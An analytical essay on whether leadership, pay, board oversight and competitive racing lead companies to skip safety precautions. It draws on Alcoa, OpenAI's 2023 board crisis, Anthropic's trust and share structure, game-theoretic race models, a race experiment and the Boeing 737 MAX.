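When Paul O'Neill became chief executive of the aluminium company Alcoa in 1987, he surprised investors at their first meeting by telling them that his priority would be worker safety. Charles Duhigg describes what followed in *The Power of Habit* (2012). The head of each business unit had to report every injury to O'Neill within 24 hours, with a plan to stop it happening again. To meet that deadline, unit heads needed to hear quickly from plant managers, who needed to hear from workers. When a young man died at an Arizona plant while clearing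 a jammed machine, O'Neill told his executives that they had killed the man and that he himself had failed.

According to Alcoa's figures, injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day fell from 1.86 per 100 workers a year to about 0.2 by the time Paul O'Neill retired as chairman in 2000. Injuries were falling across American industry in the 1990s, and a company can lower this measure by giving injured people light work. But those two factors alone don't easily explain a fall of almost 90 percent from a rate that was already lower than most manufacturers'.

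Even O'Neill's system needed outsiders to work. In 1996 a Benedictine nun raised complaints at Alcoa's shareholder meeting about conditions at a plant in Mexico. O'Neill investigated, learned that local managers hadn't told headquarters about workers made ill by fumes, and fired the executive responsible.

Blankenship and O'Neill got very different results, but leadership wasn't the only difference between their companies. Unions represented many of Alcoa's American workers and none of the miners at Upper Big Branch. The injuries O'Neill was trying to prevent also happened often enough for him to see within months whether a change had worked. Mine explosions are rare, and a low injury rate is weak evidence that a mine will avoid one. Massey, too, had boasted of an injury rate below its industry's average.

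### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

If a careless leader can do as much damage as the Massey case suggests, it matters whether anyone can remove that leader. OpenAI's founders tried to ensure that someone could by giving control of the company to a nonprofit board, which owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission and could dismiss the chief executive without investors' approval.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he was back four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many of them also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued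 the company at $86 billion.

Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist when he and other directors voted to fire Altman, testified under oath in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of turning executives against each other. He had wanted Altman removed for at least a year. He also acknowledged that much of his evidence came from a single colleague, Mira Murati, and that he hadn't checked some of the claims with the people they concerned.

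Another director, Helen Toner, said in a 2024 interview, not under oath, that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. These remain allegations. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate attributed his firing to a breakdown in trust between him and the board, not to worries about product safety. It concluded that the board had been entitled to fire him but that his conduct hadn't required it. Altman wrote in January 2025 that the episode was a failure of governance by well-meaning people, including himself.

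Nobody has shown that OpenAI would have taken more precautions without Altman. His dismissal is better evidence about the limits of a board's power. The directors had full legal power to dismiss him, but they couldn't make it last once the staff and the largest investor were prepared to rebuild the company elsewhere.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's founders?

Anthropic, founded by seven former OpenAI employees, has built more elaborate controls. It went public on November 19, 2026. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect most of the directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company.

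| Who | What they control | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Election and removal of most directors | No authority over strategy or daily management |
| The seven founders | 50.1 percent of general shareholder votes | Can't elect the trust's directors |
| Public shareholders | At most 49.9 percent of those votes | Can't outvote the founders when they agree |
| Other employees | Votes on a few specified matters | No say in most decisions |

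Anthropic's founders vote through a single share, which keeps its power even if they give away nearly all their other stock. If most of them can't agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's, and the share lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

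These arrangements protect Anthropic well against impatient shareholders. Investors who wanted a faster release couldn't vote out the directors who were delaying it. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its mission and the people it affects against profit, which makes it harder for shareholders to sue over a costly precaution.

Protection against the founders themselves is weaker. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trust works mainly by choosing directors, who supervise the executives. The trust doesn't approve individual releases. Trustees who thought the founders were being reckless would have to either persuade the directors to act or appoint new ones.

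Replacing them could be difficult. The trust elects four of the seven directors, but for one of those four seats, the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's nominee, or a removal that doesn't allege misconduct, and put the question to an employee vote, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reports. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The employees could side with the founders, as OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive. The trust can therefore be sure of filling only three seats freely, one short of a majority. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

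An empty board seat can have the same effect. In early October one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, which left three directors the trust had elected and three it hadn't. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that the chief executive broke ties under the company's charter at the time.

Anthropic hasn't published the agreement that governs the trust, and critics complained about this long before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that a supermajority of stockholders could apparently change or abolish the trust. The trust's designers had described such a rule in 2023 as a failsafe in case the trustees misused their power, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. If the rule survives and counts the founders' votes, a supermajority would need those votes, so the founders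 could protect the trust from other investors or help to end it.

Mowshowitz also doubts that the trustees are the right people to judge AI dangers, and calls the trust a good governance body rather than a safety body. Its members in October were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former head of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They could probably recognise a badly run company, but might have to rely on Anthropic's own staff to tell them whether a model was dangerous. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would still hold if the company missed a revenue target.

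### Leader, pay or the power to overrule?

Pay is the easiest of the three to change, but probably matters least. Even if options caused all the extra recalls in the study by Wowak and colleagues, tripling options' share of pay raised the probability of a recall by only about a third. Salaries and bonuses matter even less to founders with large stakes. Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). Each Anthropic founder's shares would be worth about $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, so a 10 percent fall in the share price would cost each of them more than a hundred times Amodei's 2025 pay. Their pledges to give away 80 percent of their equity reduce this incentive but don't remove it.

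Changing the leader can matter much more, especially for everyday injuries, where a determined chief executive can see what works. It is a less dependable way to prevent rare disasters. A board choosing between two sincere candidates can't easily tell which one underestimates the risk of a disaster that has never happened, and the more optimistic candidate may well want the job more.

For rare disasters, the power to overrule the leader probably matters most, because it can restrain a leader who is ruthless, mistaken or paid in a way that rewards the wrong things. But the people who hold that power have to be willing to use it. Massey's directors could have dismissed Blankenship at any time, but they kept him until he retired, almost nine months after the explosion. OpenAI's directors did dismiss their chief executive, but staff and investors got him reinstated. Anthropic's trustees have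 less financial reason than Massey's directors to ignore a problem, but they might still need the employees' support in a dispute with the founders.

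## Does racing against rivals make companies skip precautions?

A board that can dismiss a reckless chief executive may hesitate to do so if the directors believe a rival is about to win. Many precautions cost little money but take time. Two more months of testing might hurt a company only slightly in a settled market but badly in a race, where arriving first brings a large gain. If racing makes companies skip such precautions, replacing their leaders won't help much, because the new leaders will face the same rivals.

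### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave this argument a mathematical form. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

1. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
2. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins.
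3. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions count.
4. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely.

Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", meaning how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

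Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so its chance of succeeding is at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets 1 − e with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s. It will therefore undercut the leader only if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ / e.

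The leader can take precautions up to Δ / e (its lead divided by enmity) without losing the race, and it has no reason to take fewer. Its safety therefore equals that ratio, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With an enmity of 0.5, its safety rises to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. The second team could then win by setting its own safety just under 0.3, which would give it about a 30 percent chance of success. But letting the leader win is also worth 0.3 to the second team (0.6 × 0.5), so it gains nothing by undercutting. If enmity is 0.3 or lower, the leader can be completely safe without giving the second team a reason to undercut it.

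In this model, the leader with a safety of 0.3 would like to take more precautions, but if it did, a rival that took none would overtake it. The leader skips them even though nobody in the model is careless or misjudges the danger.

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, because the top two tend to be closer together. More information usually does too. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

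| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether dropping a precaution would change the result. A leader that can see a rival just behind it knows that it would, and drops nearly all its precautions. When enmity is low, however, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then more likely to be capable enough that it doesn't need to skip precautions.

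Some of the model's assumptions strongly affect its results. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that in the model, a disaster hurts every team equally. That fits a global catastrophe, but most accidents mainly hurt the company that has them and people nearby. If a disaster left the losing team as well off as losing without one, the second team in the example with an enmity of 0.5 would have less reason to undercut the leader on safety, and the leader's safety could rise from 0.6 to 0.8.

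The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. Amanda Askell and colleagues explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that it is enough for safety work to speed a company up less than other uses of the same money would. Even this weaker assumption doesn't hold for every precaution. Training an AI model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways and easier to sell, so a racing company may do plenty of it.

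Economists have since built other models, with conflicting results on whether more rivals make a race more dangerous. Polborn (2025) found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that adding more makes them less reckless. But Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that when the same resources are divided among more firms, the firms spend less of them on safety and more on speed. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained to her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. Since Polborn worked on both models, the conflict must come from their assumptions, and governments can't determine from theory alone how many AI companies would be safest.

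Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that a first-mover advantage can make companies release AI too early, but that companies may also wait too long to learn from a rival's experience.

### Can selfish companies hold back?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its precautions only once, but real companies can keep changing course as they watch their rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. When the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

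Suppose two rival firms' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both raced, but by 5 percent if both went no faster than safety knowledge advanced. If racing carried a constant risk of disaster above 5 percent a year, both would do better at the slower pace. Each might still be tempted to pull ahead while the other held back, so the slower pace may not last.

Fudenberg and Koh found that the firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, neither wants to race even if the other does, so both hold back. At risk levels in between, either pattern can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

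The firms in this model care only about profit and have no regulator, yet they still hold back. That is a serious objection to the idea that companies never hold back unless somebody forces them. However, these firms do so only because the disaster would ruin them and both know how large the risk is, so a danger that fell mainly on strangers wouldn't have the same effect.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that holding back is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they release a product, because a firm can then build a large lead before its rival notices. So information makes this race safer, whereas it usually made the race in the 2013 model more dangerous. The results differ because a firm in this model can respond when it sees its rival speeding up, and expecting that response discourages the rival from trying.

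### How much faster do racing companies go?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimated how much a race might speed up AI development. Gan's model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of the three would wipe out all of them.

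| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They still compete for the prize, but each counts the full harm its speed does to all three | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| They act separately, but speed doesn't help anyone win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the same share for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

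The gap between 18 and 69 months has two causes. The companies are competing for the prize, and they also share the hazard, so a company that slows down alone bears all the disadvantages of its delay while its two rivals get two thirds of the benefit.

Gan's formulas show how the two combine. Under a common rule, the companies accept another month of delay if it reduces the total hazard by at least r, the monthly rate at which they discount later profits. A racing company accepts it only if the reduction is at least

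N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of companies, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning. Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25 percent, π at 0.5 and κ at 0.075. The common rule's threshold is then 0.25 percent, and the racing company's is 0.75 + 7.5, or 8.25 percent. The racing company will turn down a month of delay that is 30 times as valuable as the common rule would require.

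It's harder to say how much of the danger comes from each cause, because each makes the other worse and the answer depends on which is removed first. If the reward for speed goes first, that removes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or about 91 percent. If each company already has to count the full harm of its own speed, taking away the reward accounts for only 39 percent. The average of the two is 65 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent, and the shared hazard becomes the larger cause.

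One company's restraint achieves little in this model. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would bring. By Gan's formulas, the careful company's own chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about one in a hundred.

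Extra safety work also loses some of its effect because companies feel safe enough to go faster. If all three companies raised safety's share of their computing from 5 to 25 percent, research would rise from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to about 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if the companies also followed a common rule on speed. For this reason, Gan doesn't expect the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, to slow the race.

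Another remedy, besides a common rule, would be for every company to publish its discoveries immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late, keep some research private, and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish.

None of these figures is a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing on research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that split. The model therefore shows how attractive the prize would have to be if AI companies behaved this way, but it can't show that a prize drives them. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest produces that split. The common rule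 also protects only the companies' own interests, so a rule that counted everyone else's losses would probably be stricter.

The conclusion that one company's restraint has little effect depends less on these inputs. If three developers are dangerous, each can directly control only its own part of the risk, however large the total is.

### An experiment with a race

These models show what calculating companies would do, but people make the decisions at real companies. In the 2025 edition of their report, Bengio and colleagues noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market and drew on evidence from other industries instead.

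Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, asked volunteers to play a race for money. They recruited participants online and paired them at random, and each played a company developing a new technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move took a player one step forward, and an Unsafe move took them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round:

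| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of this was the fraction of their moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version they played.

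The rules made small risks very tempting. In a game of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 units each. A player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who always chose Safe would win outright, and could expect about 99 units even with a maximum risk of 90 percent. But if both players always chose Unsafe, each could expect about 7 units.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how they played.

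Both predictions failed. In the final sample, players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both versions, and their choice of gamble didn't predict their moves. After seeing these results, Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent version, in which players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference was significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in regressions that adjusted for players' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk.

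Risky play fell only modestly as the maximum risk rose from 10 to 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other explanations in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They chose these exploratory analyses after seeing that the original predictions had failed.

The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. Players who started with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later, though this link weakened once the analysis accounted for the previous round.

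The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In the estimates for players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those who were further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

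Even the copying may be only partly real, because two people who both like taking risks will seem to copy each other if they are paired. In a separate analysis that gave each pair its own baseline, the effect of a rival's last move was smaller and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these patterns as proof that one move caused the next. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less risk they would have taken without one.

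A game between individuals can show that ordinary people, with no shareholders and no particular taste for risk, often take risks when a rival might otherwise get ahead. That makes it less likely that only greedy or reckless companies would race. But the game can't show how strongly a firm would react. A company has lawyers and engineers who may slow a hasty decision, but also investors who may demand one. The players in the experiment risked a few pounds of their own winnings. A company whose accidents hurt strangers has less financial reason to be careful than the players had, although its employees may be more reluctant to endanger other people than to risk a small bonus.

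### Car inspections and airlines

Evidence from real industries points in both directions. Many American states require emissions tests for cars, and most of these states leave the testing to private firms. Drivers want to pass, while the pollution from a faulty car mostly harms other people. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) analyzed 28 million tests from more than 11,000 stations. Stations with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

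Bennett and colleagues concluded that competition encouraged stations to offer an illegal service that customers wanted. States can't assign competitors to stations at random, so other differences between areas might explain part of the pattern. But stations lost customers whose vehicles they failed, which supports the researchers' explanation because it shows that strict stations risked losing business.

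Evidence from US airlines suggests that competition does not necessarily make companies less safe. In 1978 the United States began to remove its controls on fares and routes, and airlines started competing much harder on price. A review by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, reports that the economist Nancy Rose found accident rates between 1978 and 1986 close to their earlier trend or slightly below it. It also cites work by Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins that found a significant improvement. The results can look less favourable when researchers count only accidents with causes within the airlines' control.

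Competition may still have made some airlines less safe by leaving them short of money. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American airlines over the period 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents and other incidents, especially the smaller ones. Injury records from other industries also show that companies became less safe when they lost cash. The airline industry as a whole could become safer while its financially weakest companies fell behind.

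Airlines are a poor test of competition without safety rules, because the government kept its safety inspections when it stopped controlling fares. Airlines could compete on price, but they couldn't legally save money by skipping required maintenance. Similarly, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that drug companies are under intense pressure to reach the market first but rarely compete by cutting safety, because regulators demand extensive testing before a drug goes on sale and unsafe drugs are expensive in other ways.

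Competition seems most harmful when customers either want a precaution gone or can't tell whether it is there, and nobody else enforces it. Competition can help when customers notice the precaution's effects, as in Tsoy's model of businesses that use chatbots. Car inspection and air travel aren't races to be first, so they don't test the part of the argument that depends on a single large prize.

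### Races that nobody wants

Two companies can also race because each expects the other to. Suppose slowing down and racing are worth these amounts to a company, with the same values for its rival:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 10 | 0 |
| Company races | 8 | 4 |

Both companies would most like to slow down together, but slowing down alone is the worst result for either. A company should therefore slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If each puts the chance at 50 percent, both race, and each takes the other's racing as proof that it was right to race.

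Better information could end this race without penalties, because neither company wants to race if it is confident the other won't. But if racing against a slower rival were worth 12 instead of 8, a company would gain by racing whatever its rival did. Even companies that trusted each other's good intentions would then need an enforceable agreement.

AI companies' leaders often talk as if they were in a race they dislike. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on companies to slow down so safety research could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote the same month that no company had solved the safety problems well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

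Such statements are easy to make, and critics suspect that established companies want rules that would keep out newcomers. But a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down while refusing to do so alone. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support common rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety in order to keep up. A sincere company is hard to distinguish from a hypocritical one, since both call for restraint without slowing down.

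Companies can even start a race out of concern for safety. Imagine two companies, each of which believes that its own AI would carry a 10 percent risk of disaster and its rival's a 20 percent risk. If neither hurries, each has an even chance of winning, so each puts the overall risk at 15 percent. Suppose hurrying raises a company's own risk by a fifth, but gives it an 80 percent chance of beating a rival that doesn't hurry. A company that hurries alone would expect the risk to fall to

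0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 20 = 13.6 percent.

So hurrying looks like the responsible choice to both companies, and once both hurry, each is back to an even chance of winning. Each now puts the risk at 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 24, or 18 percent. By their own estimates, they have made the world more dangerous by trying to protect it from each other. Neither can fix this by slowing down alone, because it would then expect the risk to rise to about 21 percent.

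This may be close to what Jacob Coxon described at Anthropic, where he said staff trusted no rival to be as responsible as they were. In Armstrong's model, that distrust would count as high enmity, because a company that expects its rivals to cause a disaster would very much mind losing to them, even if it didn't want the prize for itself.

Governments can strengthen these beliefs. Lawfare, which publishes analysis of law and national security, has collected examples of American officials citing a race with China to justify moving fast. Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, ordering the wider use of AI in the military, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Senator Ted Cruz has used the same race to argue against regulating American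 developers. China does have capable AI companies, so the rivalry is real, but we can't infer from that how much harm a particular two-month delay would do.

The obvious remedy is for companies to talk to each other, but competition law makes this risky because an agreement to delay products can look like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an antitrust case may discourage AI companies from working together, even when that fear is legally mistaken. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators to clarify what was allowed. The risk probably varies by activity. Companies already share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, whereas an agreement to pause development would restrict output, which is one of the things competition law is meant to prevent.

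### Can a careful company at the front raise standards?

People who join a race for the sake of safety reply that a careful company among the leaders can show that precautions are affordable, develop methods its rivals can copy, and make customers and governments expect more of everyone. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". Holden Karnofsky's case for cheap safety measures, made while he worked there, is a version of this argument.

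Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that if one firm convincingly commits to moving more carefully, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In the experiment, people were more likely to choose Safe after a rival had done so, so rivals may copy each other's caution as well as their risk-taking.

Rivals will respond like this only if they believe the commitment. A company that can rewrite its promise when it becomes hard to keep has made a weak commitment, and Anthropic has already changed one of its pledges. Gan's result also suggests that rivals may respond too weakly, since they slowed down when one company held back but most of the danger remained.

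Joining the race can also make it more dangerous. In the earlier example, the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1. If a third team with the same enmity joins only 0.1 behind the leader, the leader's safety falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 70 to 90 percent. The newcomer does no harm if its enmity is below a third, because it would then rather lose than cut its precautions far enough to win. Its effect therefore depends on how it would behave when about to lose, which is hard to predict from its good intentions. A company founded because its rivals seemed reckless may be especially unwilling to lose to them.

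The newcomer could still do good in ways the model leaves out, such as inventing a safety method or persuading a government to require one, but the evidence for this is limited so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that several leading developers had voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but found little evidence of how well these work in the long run. It's also hard to know which measures the other developers would have adopted without the newcomer.

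Whether rivals copy a precaution probably depends more on what kind it is than on who takes it first. They have good reason to copy an inexpensive test or a safeguard that business customers have started to ask for. They have much less reason to copy a delay, because when one company waits two months, its rivals can use that time to get ahead, and they would lose that advantage by waiting too.

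## What do companies in other industries do with and without outside pressure?

Neither models of companies racing each other nor lists of famous disasters can show how often real companies skip precautions. Suppose an industry should take 10,000 obvious precautions a year. If companies skip 2 percent of them, and one skipped precaution in 200 leads to a disaster, there will be about one disaster a year. If they skip 40 percent, and one in 4,000 leads to a disaster, there will also be about one. In both cases, investigators would find a neglected precaution behind every disaster, and the news coverage would be much the same.

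Outsiders mostly examine decisions that ended in accidents and rarely see the precautions that companies skipped without an accident, which creates a selection problem. A disaster can still show in detail how a company came to skip a precaution and why nobody stopped it, but measuring the effect of outside pressure requires comparing cases with and without it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, in a different position, which changed how the plane handled near a stall. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote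 after an 18-month investigation.

MCAS activated based on the angle at which the plane met the oncoming air. The MAX had a sensor for this on each side, but the software used only one of them on any given flight. If that sensor wrongly showed too steep an angle, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots cut power to the part of the tail it was moving. These sensors stick out near the nose, where birds and boarding equipment can hit them. CNN counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment.

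Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the Air Force's KC-46 tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the tail only once each time it activated. Pilots could also switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

Boeing had a warning six years before the first crash. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. Investigators found no evidence that it told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, and no rule required it to.

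In December 2015 an engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS could malfunction if a single sensor failed. The following March, managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds and move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Boeing didn't repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts failed. After a test flight in June 2016, another engineer asked whether MCAS's repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, although he noted that a pilot could end up fighting the software. The chief project engineer had approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or what had happened in the simulator.

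### What Boeing told regulators and pilots

Boeing had a lot of money at stake in how it described the software. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million a plane if the FAA required pilots of the older 737 to train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and could order 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

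At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and more training, so they agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. In March 2016, hours after managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave it out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and investigators couldn't establish whether the technical pilot did.

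Boeing denied hiding the MCAS software. It told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that employees had repeatedly mentioned MCAS to regulators and customers and described it as new, and that FAA staff had observed the expanded version during test flights. It also said its experts had considered the possibility of a faulty sensor and concluded that pilots could handle it with familiar procedures.

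On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, realised what to do, and the plane landed safely. The next day a different crew took off in the same plane. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions within ten days, but neither named MCAS, and the FAA had deleted a mention of the software from its draft. Boeing explained MCAS to airlines on November 10, after some had asked. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In January 2019 Boeing was still arguing for the lowest level of training on MCAS, which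 pilots could complete by reading printed material.

On March 10, 2019, another faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and all 157 people aboard died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted. *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) reports that the two crashes killed 346 people and cost Boeing billions of dollars.

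### Which of Boeing's precautions were obvious?

Everyone involved knew of the six precautions below, so the table applies only the other two tests for an obvious precaution.

| Precaution | Cheap beside the expected harm? | Urged by insiders or standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Have MCAS use both sensors | Probably, since the plane already carried both | Yes, the tanker used at least two |
| Repeat the failure analysis after the redesign | Yes, it needed only staff time | Probably, since the redesign made MCAS much more powerful |
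| Describe MCAS in the pilots' manual | Yes, unless it led to simulator training | Probably, since Boeing had to ask to leave it out |
| Train pilots in a simulator | Unclear | Some foreign airlines asked for it |
| Name MCAS right after the first crash | Yes | Yes, the FAA's draft named it |
| Ground the fleet after the first crash | Depends on the risk at the time | No, regulators acted only after the second crash |

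The case is strongest for using both sensors. Boeing relied on pilots to respond quickly if MCAS went wrong, and its own simulator test gave it reason to doubt that they would.

It is less clear that simulator training would have been worth its cost. If a life is worth $10 million, the deaths alone in the two crashes were a loss of about $3.5 billion. Suppose the training would have cost roughly as much as the discount to Southwest. At $200 million, it would have been worth buying if it lowered the chance of such a loss by about 6 percentage points, and at $400 million by about 12. An honest engineer in 2016 might have expected a much smaller reduction.

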